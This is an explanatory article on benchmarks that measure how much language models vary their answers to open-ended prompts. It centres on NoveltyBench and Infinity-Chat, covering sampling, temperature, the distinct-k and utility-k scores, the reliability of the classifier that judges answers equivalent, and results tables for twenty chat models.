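# NoveltyBench, Infinity-Chat and other tests of whether language models vary their answers

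## Why ask a model the same question many times

Output diversity is the extent to which a language model's answers differ when a request allows many good ones. Chat models such as ChatGPT often show little of it. For their benchmark *NoveltyBench* (2025), Zhang, Diddee and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI released in 2024, for the best car to get in 2023. They asked five times, each time in a fresh conversation. The wording of the replies varied, but all five recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Eight of the researchers then answered the same question and named eight different cars, including a Honda Civic and a Volvo XC90.

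The researchers chose this example for display, and eight colleagues at one university don't represent car buyers in general, but it shows what several recent benchmarks try to measure. The car question is an open-ended prompt, meaning one with many acceptable answers. Nobody who asked it once would have noticed anything odd, because the RAV4 Hybrid is a reasonable car to recommend. The sameness appears only when someone compares several answers.

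### A reply is one draw from a distribution

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for". In their toy example, with a vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one word at random according to those odds, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

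$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_i P(w_i \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A model and a prompt together define a probability for every answer the model could give, and the reply a user sees is one draw from that distribution.

A setting named temperature controls how random each draw is. The model first gives every candidate word a raw score $u$, and the software divides the scores by the temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities:

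$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin work this through for their four words:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities unchanged. Near zero, it picks the most likely word nearly every time, so the same prompt keeps producing the same text regardless of the other words' probabilities. Very high temperatures make all words about equally likely, which produces gibberish. Zhang and colleagues sampled at 1. Testers can't always choose the temperature now. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores any temperature a user sets.

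A model can sample each word with some randomness and still give much the same answer every time. Each of GPT-4o's five replies had to name a car at some point. If the model puts nearly all its probability on "Toyota" there, and then on "RAV4", randomness elsewhere changes only the phrasing. The five replies fit this pattern, since they all name the RAV4 in different wording.

Repeated sampling, which means sending the same prompt many times in separate conversations, estimates a model's distribution of answers from its outputs alone. Small samples give a rough estimate. If GPT-4o recommended the RAV4 half the time, five in a row would come up in about 3% of attempts, so the true share is probably well above half. But five in a row cannot distinguish a share of 80% from one of 99%. Detecting rare answers takes larger samples. An answer that a model gives one time in twenty has a 40% chance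 of appearing at least once in ten samples, and a 92% chance in fifty. NoveltyBench draws ten answers to a prompt, while Infinity-Chat, the other main benchmark in this field, draws fifty.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two conferences, COLM 2024 and ICLR 2025, and found that over 90% of them judged a model on a single answer or on its best one. This is sensible for a question with one right answer. But on the car question, a model that recommends the RAV4 every time gets the same score as a model that spreads its recommendations over eight equally good cars, so a developer trying to raise that score has no reason to prefer the second model.

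People who use the models are limited in much the same way as those benchmarks, because an ordinary chat window shows one reply. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models about how they cope with this. One had her husband and a graduate student run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times to catch rarer behaviour. Another complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from a different one, which makes it hard to tell whether changing the model or prompt has had any effect.

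### Base models, chat models and mode collapse

The mode of a distribution is its most probable value. Mode collapse here means that a model's answers concentrate on one or a few of the many acceptable ones. The term does not imply a particular cause, but much of the research on causes looks at how developers train chat models.

Developers first train a model to predict each next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, as a quiz page would. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model. Developers train it to imitate good responses to example instructions. They also show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train the model to produce the preferred kind, often using a reward model, which is a separate model that learns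 from people's choices to score the quality of any answer. Many researchers trace mode collapse to post-training, and a later section compares base models with the chat models made from them.

This field also uses reward models to check the quality of answers. A model can easily vary its answers by producing nonsense, so a benchmark needs to measure quality as well as variety. NoveltyBench takes its quality scores from a reward model.

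Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variety depends wholly on the task. Any variation is an error when a user asks for the capital of France, while a brainstorming session fails if the same idea keeps coming back. One prompt can call for both consistency and variety. A model asked how to manage severe chronic pain should give the same medical facts and dosage warnings each time, but still set out a range of treatments. Zhang and colleagues concede that a user asking the car question may want a steady recommendation, whereas a steady answer is plainly wrong when the user asks for a roll of a twenty-sided die.

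### Variety, similarity between models, and originality

Suppose that GPT-4o always recommended the RAV4, Claude always the Civic and Gemini always a Mazda. Each model would show complete within-model repetition, meaning that its own answers to the same prompt were all alike. Cross-model similarity, the likeness between different models' answers to the same prompt, would be as low as possible, and a buyer who asked all three would get three suggestions. Now suppose that all three drew at random from the same list of twenty cars. Each model's answers would vary, but switching models would help the buyer no more than asking the same model again.

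Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) introduced Infinity-Chat in *Artificial Hivemind*. They measure repetition within one model separately from similarity between models, and they consider the similarity between models more serious. A user can get around one model's repetition by asking several models, but only if their answers differ.

The distinction also affects how to interpret a comparison with people. As Zhang and colleagues note, any one person would probably name the same car if asked repeatedly. The eight cars came from eight people, and the five RAV4s came from one system. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the model's role. It is normal for a single adviser to have a settled opinion, but when millions of people ask the same model the same question, they all get an opinion that would otherwise have been one among many.

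Originality, by contrast, concerns how an answer relates to what people have already written. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished what is new to a whole culture from what is new only to one person or system. *CLIN* (2026), a method for scoring short literary texts in Persian, draws on this distinction. *GENIE* (2026), a measure of novelty in stories, notes that any judgement of novelty needs a reference point. Earlier studies have compared a model's answers with its other answers, other models' answers, human answers or the model's training text.

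Originality and variety are separate qualities. Language models asked to invent a fictional character very often use the name "Elara Voss". Reif and colleagues report that the name did not appear in public records or published text before 2023, so it was original by the standard of human writing. It is also a cliché, because so many models produce it so often. Conversely, a model that answered ten requests for a joke with ten old jokes from different books would be varied but wholly unoriginal.

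Researchers who measure originality compare a text with a large store of existing writing. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) scores a text by how much of it could be rebuilt from snippets already on the web. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the harmonic mean of a quality score and the share of a text's short word sequences that are absent from the model's training data. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so gibberish full of unseen phrases scores poorly. This precaution is wise because rare wording is often not creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), expert writers closely read human and machine text, and they did not consider about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter for rare word sequences to be creative.

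NoveltyBench and Infinity-Chat measure how much a model's answers vary and how similar different models' answers are, but not whether the answers are original. The name NoveltyBench can mislead here, because the benchmark counts an answer as new if it differs from the model's earlier answers to the same prompt, even if it already appears on many web pages.

### Why counting shared words is not enough

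Measuring variety requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. The obvious automatic rule is to count the words they share, but wording and content can vary independently. "Go for the RAV4" and "Toyota's hybrid SUV would be my pick" share no words and give the same advice. "The best car to get in 2023 is the Honda Civic" and "The best car to get in 2023 is the Volvo XC90" are worded almost identically but recommend different cars. A popular word-based measure, distinct-n, is the share of all n-word sequences in a set of texts that are unique, and a high figure is meant to indicate a diverse set. It is unrelated to distinct-k, NoveltyBench's count of different answers.

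The standard demonstration that answers can vary in wording without varying in content predates chat models. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) paid people to write replies to prompts such as "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" Each writer first gave five replies as different in content as possible, such as "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" The writer then rephrased one of the five replies five times, with results such as "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". A good measure of content diversity should tell the two sets apart, even though both vary in wording.

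For replies in dialogue, distinct-n had a correlation of only 0.34 with whether a set was varied in content, where 1 would be perfect. Even with the best possible cut-off, it sorted only 67% of the sets correctly, compared with 50% by chance. A measure that used embeddings, explained below, reached a correlation of 0.59. People who rated how diverse each set looked reached 0.63, and their lead over the automatic measures was wider in a task with looser prompts.

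Tevet and Berant also compared distinct-n with human ratings on text that models had generated at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. Distinct-n followed the temperature more closely than the human ratings did. They concluded that temperature changes a model's phrasing much more than its content. The models were GPT-2 and one of its contemporaries, far weaker than any current chat model, so this conclusion may not carry over unchanged, though GPT-4o's five phrasings of one recommendation fit it well. The finding that distinct-n is weak does not depend on these models, because people wrote the replies in the content test.

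Later work has leaned heavily on embedding similarity instead. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Treating two lists $a$ and $b$ as arrows in space, the measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings is 1 when the vectors point the same way and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. Its advantage over distinct-n is that paraphrases score high even if they share no words. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) stresses that two answers to the same prompt already share a topic and usually a format, so their similarity starts high even when the ideas differ.

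Recent evidence also makes word overlap look less hopeless than it did in 2020. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people judge how close in meaning 90 pairs of chat-model answers were. Embedding similarity between whole answers correlated with those judgements at 0.42. Two old overlap scores, BLEU from machine translation and ROUGE-L from summarisation, reached 0.54 and 0.53, and comparing embeddings sentence by sentence did best, at 0.61. With 90 pairs, the gap between 0.42 and 0.54 could be chance, so this evidence doesn't justify ranking overlap above embeddings. Overlap probably holds up here because chat models' answers that share many words tend to share content too. Tevet and Berant had deliberately broken that link by telling their writers to vary the wording regardless of content.

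## NoveltyBench: its prompts and its two scores

NoveltyBench contains 1,100 open-ended prompts. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 by hand and took 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. A tester samples ten answers to each prompt, and a program groups equivalent answers together. Distinct-k is the number of groups among k answers. Utility-k combines this variety with a quality score for each answer.

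### The prompts

The hand-written prompts fall into four categories. Randomness prompts are requests for a random result, such as the roll of an imaginary 20-sided die. Factual prompts, such as a request to name one capital city in Africa, have many correct answers. Creative prompts are requests for a riddle, a poem or a story. Subjective prompts are requests for opinions and recommendations, and include the question about the best car to get in 2023.

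Several of these prompts call for exactly one answer. A prompt about where to buy a leather wallet, for example, includes the words "Please just give me one suggestion". Without that restriction, a model could reply with a varied list of ten shops, but ten such lists might all be alike. Limiting the model to one answer shows which answers it tends to give.

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sorted the same 100 prompts by the kind of variety a user would want. They counted 44 requests for advice or opinions, 23 creative tasks, 16 factual questions with several right answers, 14 random choices and 2 encyclopedia-style questions. They judged that the last prompt has a single correct answer, so a model should give the same answer every time.

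The other 1,000 prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Zhang and colleagues removed unsafe prompts with Llama Guard 3, a model that detects harmful content. They then removed duplicates from the same internet address, so that one heavy user's interests could not fill the set. Finally, GPT-4o picked out the prompts that met four conditions:

- The prompt allows several valid and distinct answers.
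- Both the prompt and the desired answer are in English.
- The answer is ordinary text, not code or an image.
- The prompt makes a single, clear request.

The instructions to GPT-4o listed asking for a salmon recipe and asking for a chess move as suitable requests. They classed asking for a specific fact, or for a rewrite of text the user supplies, as unsuitable. Their example of an unclear request was just the words "espresso machine".

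Zhang and colleagues printed ten of the selected prompts, drawn at random, and at least two look unsuitable. One is a request to introduce the audit as a research method in social science, and good answers to that should be much the same. Another, "Value yourself as a star, sun, and a tall man", is unclear. There is also a prompt about the best free VPN services. A good reply to it already lists several, so ten good replies will overlap. Since every model answers the same prompts, these cases probably don't distort comparisons between models much, but they do lower the highest count that a sensible model could reach.

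The WildChat prompts also dominate the results. A model's overall score is its average over all 1,100 prompts, so they supply 91% of it.

### From pairs of answers to a count

NoveltyBench treats two answers as the same if they are functionally equivalent, meaning that a user who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other. New wording alone doesn't make an answer different, and how much else has to change depends on the request. Naming a different car is enough for the car question, but it is less clear how much the plot of a story about a wizard has to change before a second story is worth reading.

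Short answers can be hard to classify too. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to vary its answers and prints four of its replies to the wallet prompt. Two recommend the same brand, Bellroy, for different reasons. Li and colleagues call these two meaningfully distinct, but they would be the same answer under the standard that counts five recommendations of the RAV4 as one.

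To automate the test, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,100 pairs of answers from a range of models, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. One team member labelled each pair as equivalent or different. The team then used 1,000 of the pairs to fine-tune, or further train, DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model that classifies text instead of writing it. They kept the other 100 for testing.

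The results viewer on the NoveltyBench project site explains how the program uses this classifier. It takes the ten answers in order, and the first answer starts a class of its own. For each later answer, the program picks one member of every existing class at random and runs the classifier on the two texts. If the new answer matches any of those members, it joins that class. If it matches none, it starts a new one. With $c_i$ as the class of the $i$-th answer, distinct-k is the number of different classes:

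$$\text{distinct}_k = |\{c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_k\}|$$

GPT-4o's five recommendations of the RAV4 have a distinct-5 of 1, and the eight researchers' eight cars have a distinct-8 of 8.

The highest score to expect depends on the prompt and on k, the number of answers per prompt. If a prompt asks for a roll of a fair 20-sided die, ten perfectly random answers would include about 8.0 different numbers on average, not 10. *String Seed of Thought* (2025), which tests a way of prompting models for more varied answers, uses eight answers per prompt, which would lower that average to 6.7. Distinct-8 and distinct-10 scores are therefore not comparable.

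A count also doesn't show which answers come up or how often. Zhang and colleagues printed five of GPT-4o's rolls of the 20-sided die, which were 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. These include four different numbers, close to the average of 4.5 for a fair die, but a fair die would land on 13 or higher five times in a row only about 1% of the time. Ten answers have a distinct-10 of 3 whether the three different answers appear eight, one and one times or four, three and three times.

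### How often the classifier is right

On the 100 test pairs, the classifier did better than every alternative that Zhang and colleagues tried, including the word-overlap scores BLEU and ROUGE and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini fine-tuned for the task. But their paper gives two figures for the classifier's accuracy, 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix.

The appendix contains a clue to which is correct. It also reports an F1 score of 0.811. F1 is a measure of how well a classifier picks out one category, here probably the equivalent pairs. If $T$ is the number of pairs it correctly put in that category and $E$ is its total number of errors, then

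$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{2T + E}$$

An accuracy of 79% on 100 pairs means 21 errors, and $T = 45$ then gives 0.811. With the 29 errors implied by 71%, no whole-number value of $T$ gives 0.811, so the 71% is probably a slip. Li and colleagues, whose team includes NoveltyBench's first author, also give 79% for the original classifier on 100 held-out pairs.

The test used only 100 pairs, though, so with 79 correct, the true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 70% to 86%. The classifier gives each pair a score, and a cut-off determines whether that score counts as "same" or "different". If the team chose the cut-off using the same 100 pairs, accuracy on new pairs would tend to be lower.

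The program needs between 9 comparisons (if all the answers are alike) and 45 (if all differ) to sort ten answers, so errors build up. Suppose each comparison goes wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. Ten answers that are really the same would then score about 1.6 on average, and ten that are really different would score about 7. Random errors push scores towards the middle, so they hide differences between models more than they create them. Errors could create a difference if the classifier made more mistakes with one model's writing style than with another's.

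Outside evidence on the classifier is less favourable. Jain and colleagues took 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers to prompts from five datasets, including NoveltyBench, and had eleven professional annotators decide whether the two answers in each pair were meaningfully different. The annotators agreed with one another about 90% of the time. The classifier's verdicts correlated with the majority vote at 0.60, lower than a simple measure of shared vocabulary (0.63) and one based on embedding similarity (0.78).

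The classifier did worst where people found it easiest to tell answers apart. People can easily see, for example, that *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince* are different answers to a request for a Harry Potter book. On factual questions with several right answers, annotators agreed 99% of the time, but the classifier's correlation with them was only 0.13. On random choices it was 0.45. Each correlation rests on only 15 pairs, so the exact values are unreliable. By Jain and colleagues' count, 30 of the 100 hand-written prompts are of these two types. That is under 3% of the whole benchmark, but the hand-written prompts are the ones that people also answered, so any weakness here affects the comparison with people more than the overall scores.

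The evidence conflicts on whether using a large chat model as the judge would help. Jain and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models a definition of "different" suited to each type of prompt, and the models' verdicts correlated with the annotators' at 0.90 to 0.94. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini did worse than the classifier. They gave the judges one general definition for all prompts, which may explain part of the gap. The choice of test pairs probably matters too. Li and colleagues used held-out pairs from NoveltyBench, which favour the classifier because it learned from the same labelling. Jain and colleagues used fresh annotators, who didn't share the original labeller's habits, and this kind of test is closer to what a user of the benchmark needs to know.

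According to Li and colleagues, the original classifier is also limited to reading 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so it may miss the difference between two long stories that start alike and then diverge. They trained a replacement that reads up to 8,192 tokens, using the same labels. It scored 78% on the held-out pairs, about the same as the original.

These weaknesses carry over into other research. *String Seed of Thought* and *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) rely on the same classifier. Li and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for answers that their replacement classed as different, then measured the result with the original classifier. Both classifiers were trained on the same labels, so the model could have scored higher by exploiting a quirk in those labels, and this test would not have shown it.

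### Answers that partly overlap

In mathematics, an equivalence relation must be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. A reader's judgments about whether one answer adds anything useful to another need not be transitive. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains, its suggestions included Silver Mist, Luna Mist and Luna Cascade. A reader might reasonably think that Luna Mist adds little to Silver Mist, and that Luna Cascade adds little to Luna Mist, but that Luna Cascade does add something to Silver Mist.

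If the classifier gives those three verdicts, the same three names can get different scores, depending on their order and a random draw. In the order Silver Mist, Luna Cascade, Luna Mist, the first two names start separate classes and the third joins one of them, so the count is 2. In the order Silver Mist, Luna Mist, Luna Cascade, the first two form one class, and the program compares Luna Cascade with a random member of that class. Half the time it draws Luna Mist, finds a match and counts 1. The other half it draws Silver Mist, finds no match and counts 2.

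Jain and colleagues avoid this by comparing every pair of answers, linking those that match, and counting the separate clusters of linked answers. The three horse names form one cluster in any order. But a chain of small overlaps can pull very different answers into a single cluster, and one mistaken link merges two clusters. Their counts are stable but tend to be lower than those from NoveltyBench's rule. With NoveltyBench's rule, averaging over 1,100 prompts evens out most of the luck in a model's overall score, but the count for any single prompt remains rough.

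### Utility-k

Ten different nonsensical answers would get the highest possible distinct-k score. Utility-k is meant to prevent this by estimating how much a user would gain from a series of answers. The imagined user reads the first answer and, after each one, goes on to the next with probability $p$. Zhang and colleagues call $p$ the user's patience and set it to 0.8. Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel used the same idea in 2008 to score search engines, whose users work down a list of results and may stop at any point.

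An answer earns its quality score $u_i$, from 1 to 10, only if it belongs to a class that has not come up before. A repeat earns nothing:

$$U_k = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\,n_2 u_2 + p^2 n_3 u_3 + \dots + p^{k-1} n_k u_k}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

$U_k$ is utility-k, and $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is new and 0 if it is a repeat. $p^{i-1}$ is the chance that the user reaches answer $i$. It is 1 for the first answer, 0.64 for the third and 0.26 for the seventh. The bottom of the fraction is the average number of answers the user reads, which is about 4.5 when $k = 10$. Utility-k is the quality gained from new answers per answer read, and its maximum is 10.

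Take ten answers of quality 8, where only those at positions 1, 3 and 7 are new. Dividing by the average number of answers read is the same as multiplying by 0.224, so

$$\text{utility}_{10} = 0.224 \times 8 \times (1 + 0.64 + 0.262) \approx 3.41$$

The table compares this case with three others. The last column shows what happens if the user always reads all ten answers.

| Ten answers | distinct-10 | utility-10, patience 0.8 | utility-10, patience 1 |
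|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 8, new at positions 1, 3 and 7 | 3 | 3.41 | 2.40 |
| Quality 8, new at positions 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 4.37 | 2.40 |
| Quality 3, all different | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Quality 8, all the same | 1 | 1.79 | 0.80 |

With patience set to 0.8, three good answers score higher than ten poor ones, even when the good ones are spread out. A model that gave the same answer ten times would score only 2.24, even if that answer had a perfect quality of 10.

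Moving the new answers to the front raises the score from 3.41 to 4.37 for the same set of answers. For a single prompt, the order is largely luck because the ten answers come from separate conversations. Over many prompts, however, new answers tend to appear sooner when a model spreads its choices evenly, which raises its average score. If ten answers of quality 8 fall into groups of four, three and three, their average utility over all possible orders is about 4.01. With groups of eight, one and one, the average is 3.31. Distinct-k is 3 in both cases, so only utility-k reflects how evenly the answers are spread.

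The choice of patience can change which model wins. At a patience of 0, the user reads only one answer, so utility-k measures only quality, not variety. At 1, all ten positions carry equal weight, and the ten poor answers in the table score higher than the three good ones. The order flips at about 0.88, slightly above the benchmark's value of 0.8. Li and colleagues set patience to 1 in their own NoveltyBench runs, but their main results are counts of distinct answers, which patience doesn't affect. The value of 0.8 is an assumption about users, and Zhang and colleagues call for studies of how people actually interact with language models.

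NoveltyBench collects its answers in separate conversations, but someone who wants another suggestion will often ask for it in the same conversation, where the model's earlier answers are part of its input. Utility-k better describes a user who starts a new conversation for each request, or many users who each ask once and then compare answers.

### Where the quality scores come from

The quality scores come from the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. Its raw scores have no natural scale, so Zhang and colleagues mapped them to whole numbers from 1 to 10 by calibrating them on MT-Bench, an older benchmark in which a chat model grades answers on that scale.

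If the people whose choices trained the reward model tended to prefer familiar answers, it will score unusual answers lower even when they are good, and utility-k will penalise some of the variety it is meant to reward. A later section covers evidence on such errors. Jain and colleagues also object that a reward model does not explicitly distinguish between kinds of task. On the dice prompt, every number from 1 to 20 is an equally good roll, so any difference in quality score between two valid rolls can only reflect how the model phrased them.

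A rerun by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, suggests how much the utility score depends on the reward model. The Institute's version of NoveltyBench, which runs in its open-source testing software Inspect, uses a much smaller reward model by default. In December 2025 it gave GPT-4o mini a distinct-10 of 2.62, close to the 2.65 in Zhang and colleagues' paper, but a utility-10 of 3.55, up from 3.11. On the project's leaderboard of 20 models, 3.11 ranks eleventh and 3.55 would rank fifth. Other models' scores would presumably change with the reward model too, so this isn't a real rise in rank, and utility scores are comparable only if they come from the same reward model.

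### Later versions of the scoring

The distinct-10 scores on the NoveltyBench site's leaderboard need correcting. In August 2025 they were exactly one higher than those in the corrected paper, and every entry was still dated 27 March 2025. GPT-4o, for example, had 3.88 on the site and 2.88 in the paper. The utility scores were the same in both, so the mistake seems to affect only distinct-10.

Reruns mostly support the lower figures. The Institute's 2.62 for GPT-4o mini is close to the paper's 2.65 and far from the site's 3.65. Li and colleagues measured 5.28 for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, which is close to the corrected 5.24 and well below the site's 6.24. Their 2.95 for the larger Llama-3.3-70B is inconclusive because it falls about halfway between the site's 3.49 and the corrected 2.49. Distinct-10 scores from that leaderboard need one subtracted before they are quoted.

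The Inspect version keeps the original classifier, the ten answers per prompt and the patience of 0.8. Its cut-off for sameness, 0.102, also comes from the original code, though testers can change it. Updates in December 2025 and February 2026 dealt with download errors and version numbers and did not change the scoring. Besides using a different reward model by default, the Inspect version runs only the 100 hand-written prompts unless the tester selects the WildChat set. GPT-4o mini's distinct-10 was 2.86 on the hand-written prompts and 2.59 on the WildChat ones, so even a default run's distinct-10 isn't directly comparable with the published averages.

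## NoveltyBench: what it found about size, quality and people

In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran NoveltyBench on 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Meta. Each model answered all 1,100 prompts ten times in separate conversations, at a temperature of 1 and without web search or other tools. Most companies' services default to less random settings, so developers who keep the defaults would probably see even less variety from the same models.

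The table gives the corrected scores, averaged over all prompts. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The table lists each family from smallest model to largest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish sizes for Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, so those models follow the order of the companies' product tiers, with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro last.

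| Family | Model | distinct-10 | utility-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3.5 Haiku | 1.94 | 2.50 |
| | 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| | 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| | GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemini | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.83 | 3.20 |
| | 2.0 Flash | 2.81 | 3.17 |
| | 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| | 1.5 Pro | 1.85 | 2.73 |
| Command R (Cohere) | R7B | 3.58 | 3.35 |
| | R | 2.68 | 2.98 |
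| | R+ | 2.79 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| | 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| | 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| | 3.2 3B | 5.10 | 3.24 |
| | 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| | 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| | 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |

All nine Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models averaged fewer than three different answers out of ten. Unsuitable prompts lower the scores a little. GPT-4o decided which WildChat prompts to include, and when Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions, they agreed with only 85. But unsuitable prompts can't explain scores this low, since Gemma 2 2B averaged 5.66 different answers to the same prompts.

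The Llama models that Zhang and colleagues tested were almost certainly chat models, although the paper's results table uses names such as "Llama-3.2-1B", and Meta usually adds "Instruct" to the names of its chat versions. If they were base models, the smaller ones might vary their answers because they had no post-training, rather than because of their size. But Zhang and colleagues write that they studied models adapted to hold conversations and follow instructions. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, also list the same five Llama models as "instruct", with identical utility scores. NoveltyBench's results therefore contain no direct evidence about base models.

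### Do larger models vary their answers less?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models often vary their answers less than smaller ones in the same family. Without Gemini 1.5 Pro, the table allows 13 comparisons between a model and the next larger one in its family. The larger model varies its answers less in eight of them and more in five.

Gemma 2 is the clearest case in favour. Its three models belong to one generation, and their scores fall from 5.66 to 3.25 to 3.03 as the models get larger, with nearly all of the drop between 2B and 9B.

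Llama 3 scores generally fall as the models get larger, but the 8B model scores slightly above the 3B one and the 405B model well above the 70B one. These five models come from three releases, so they differ in training as well as size. Claude 3 Opus also scores higher than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, which goes against the claim that smaller models vary their answers more, but Opus belongs to an earlier generation. Within the 3.5 generation, the smaller model, Haiku, varies its answers more than Sonnet.

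GPT-4o is a clearer exception, since it scores higher than GPT-4o mini. In Cohere's family, the score falls sharply from R7B to R, then rises slightly for R+.

The gaps of 0.1 or more are probably not due to random sampling, because the UK AI Security Institute's rerun of GPT-4o mini and Li and colleagues' rerun of Llama 3.1 8B were both within 0.04 of the original figures. A different set of prompts could still reverse the smallest gaps, and the 0.02 gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Flash is too small to be meaningful.

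In the table, the very small models vary their answers a lot, but beyond about 9 billion parameters size seems to make little difference. Gemma 2 9B scores 3.25, and Llama 3.1 405B, which is 45 times as large, scores 3.20. But Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size as Gemma 2 9B, scores 5.24, about two answers more, so something in how Meta and Google trained these models must matter a good deal.

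The finding about very small models has an exception. In *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a distinct score of 3.09 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which is about the same as Gemma 2 27B. The levelling-off above 9B may also be specific to Gemma and Llama. On Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues found that similarity kept rising with size in Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 family, with 14% of results in the highest band of similarity for the 3B model, 34% for the 14B model and 48% for the 72B.

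### Scores for newer models

Published NoveltyBench scores for models released since early 2025 are scarce. In August 2025 NoveltyBench's leaderboard still listed only the original 20 models. Schapiro and colleagues, who were testing whether word-association puzzles predict how creative a model is, compiled a longer list in May 2026, but for NoveltyBench it contains only utility scores:

| Model | utility-10 |
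|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | 3.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.26 |

These additions need some caution. Schapiro and colleagues don't explain who ran the benchmark on these models, or with which reward model.

If the scores are comparable, they further weaken the case that size explains the differences in utility. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters but score 3.72 and 2.87, so the low score of the 70B model in the original table can't be due to size alone. Among the Llama 3.1 models, utility falls from 3.76 at 8B to 3.72 at 70B and 3.39 at 405B, a much gentler decline than when different Llama releases are mixed. Gemma changes more between releases, from 3.77 for Gemma 2 27B to 2.26 for Gemma 3 27B, which is lower than any of the original 20 models.

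In these two pairs, the newer chat model is more repetitive, but other pairs don't fit that pattern. Qwen3 235B scores higher than all but two of the original 20, and well above the 3.09 that Schapiro and colleagues list for its predecessor, Qwen2.5 72B. Gemini 2.0 Pro gave more different answers than Gemini 1.5 Pro, although its utility was slightly lower.

Neither the leaderboard nor the longer list has a NoveltyBench score for any GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2.5 model. *String Seed of Thought* reports that DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, gave an average of 4.70 different answers on the hand-written prompts and 3.39 on the WildChat ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others because that test used eight answers per prompt, a temperature of 0.6 and a prompt that already asked for varied output. The NoveltyBench results describe the leading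 models of early 2025, and it isn't known how those of late 2026 would do.

### How quality changes the ranking

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of the 20 models, averaging 6.74 different answers out of ten. It ranked fifteenth on utility, which reflects both variety and quality, with a score of 2.81. Llama 3.1 405B scored 3.39 on utility, though it gave fewer than half as many different answers. Gemma 2 2B ranked second on variety and first on utility, with a score of 4.63.

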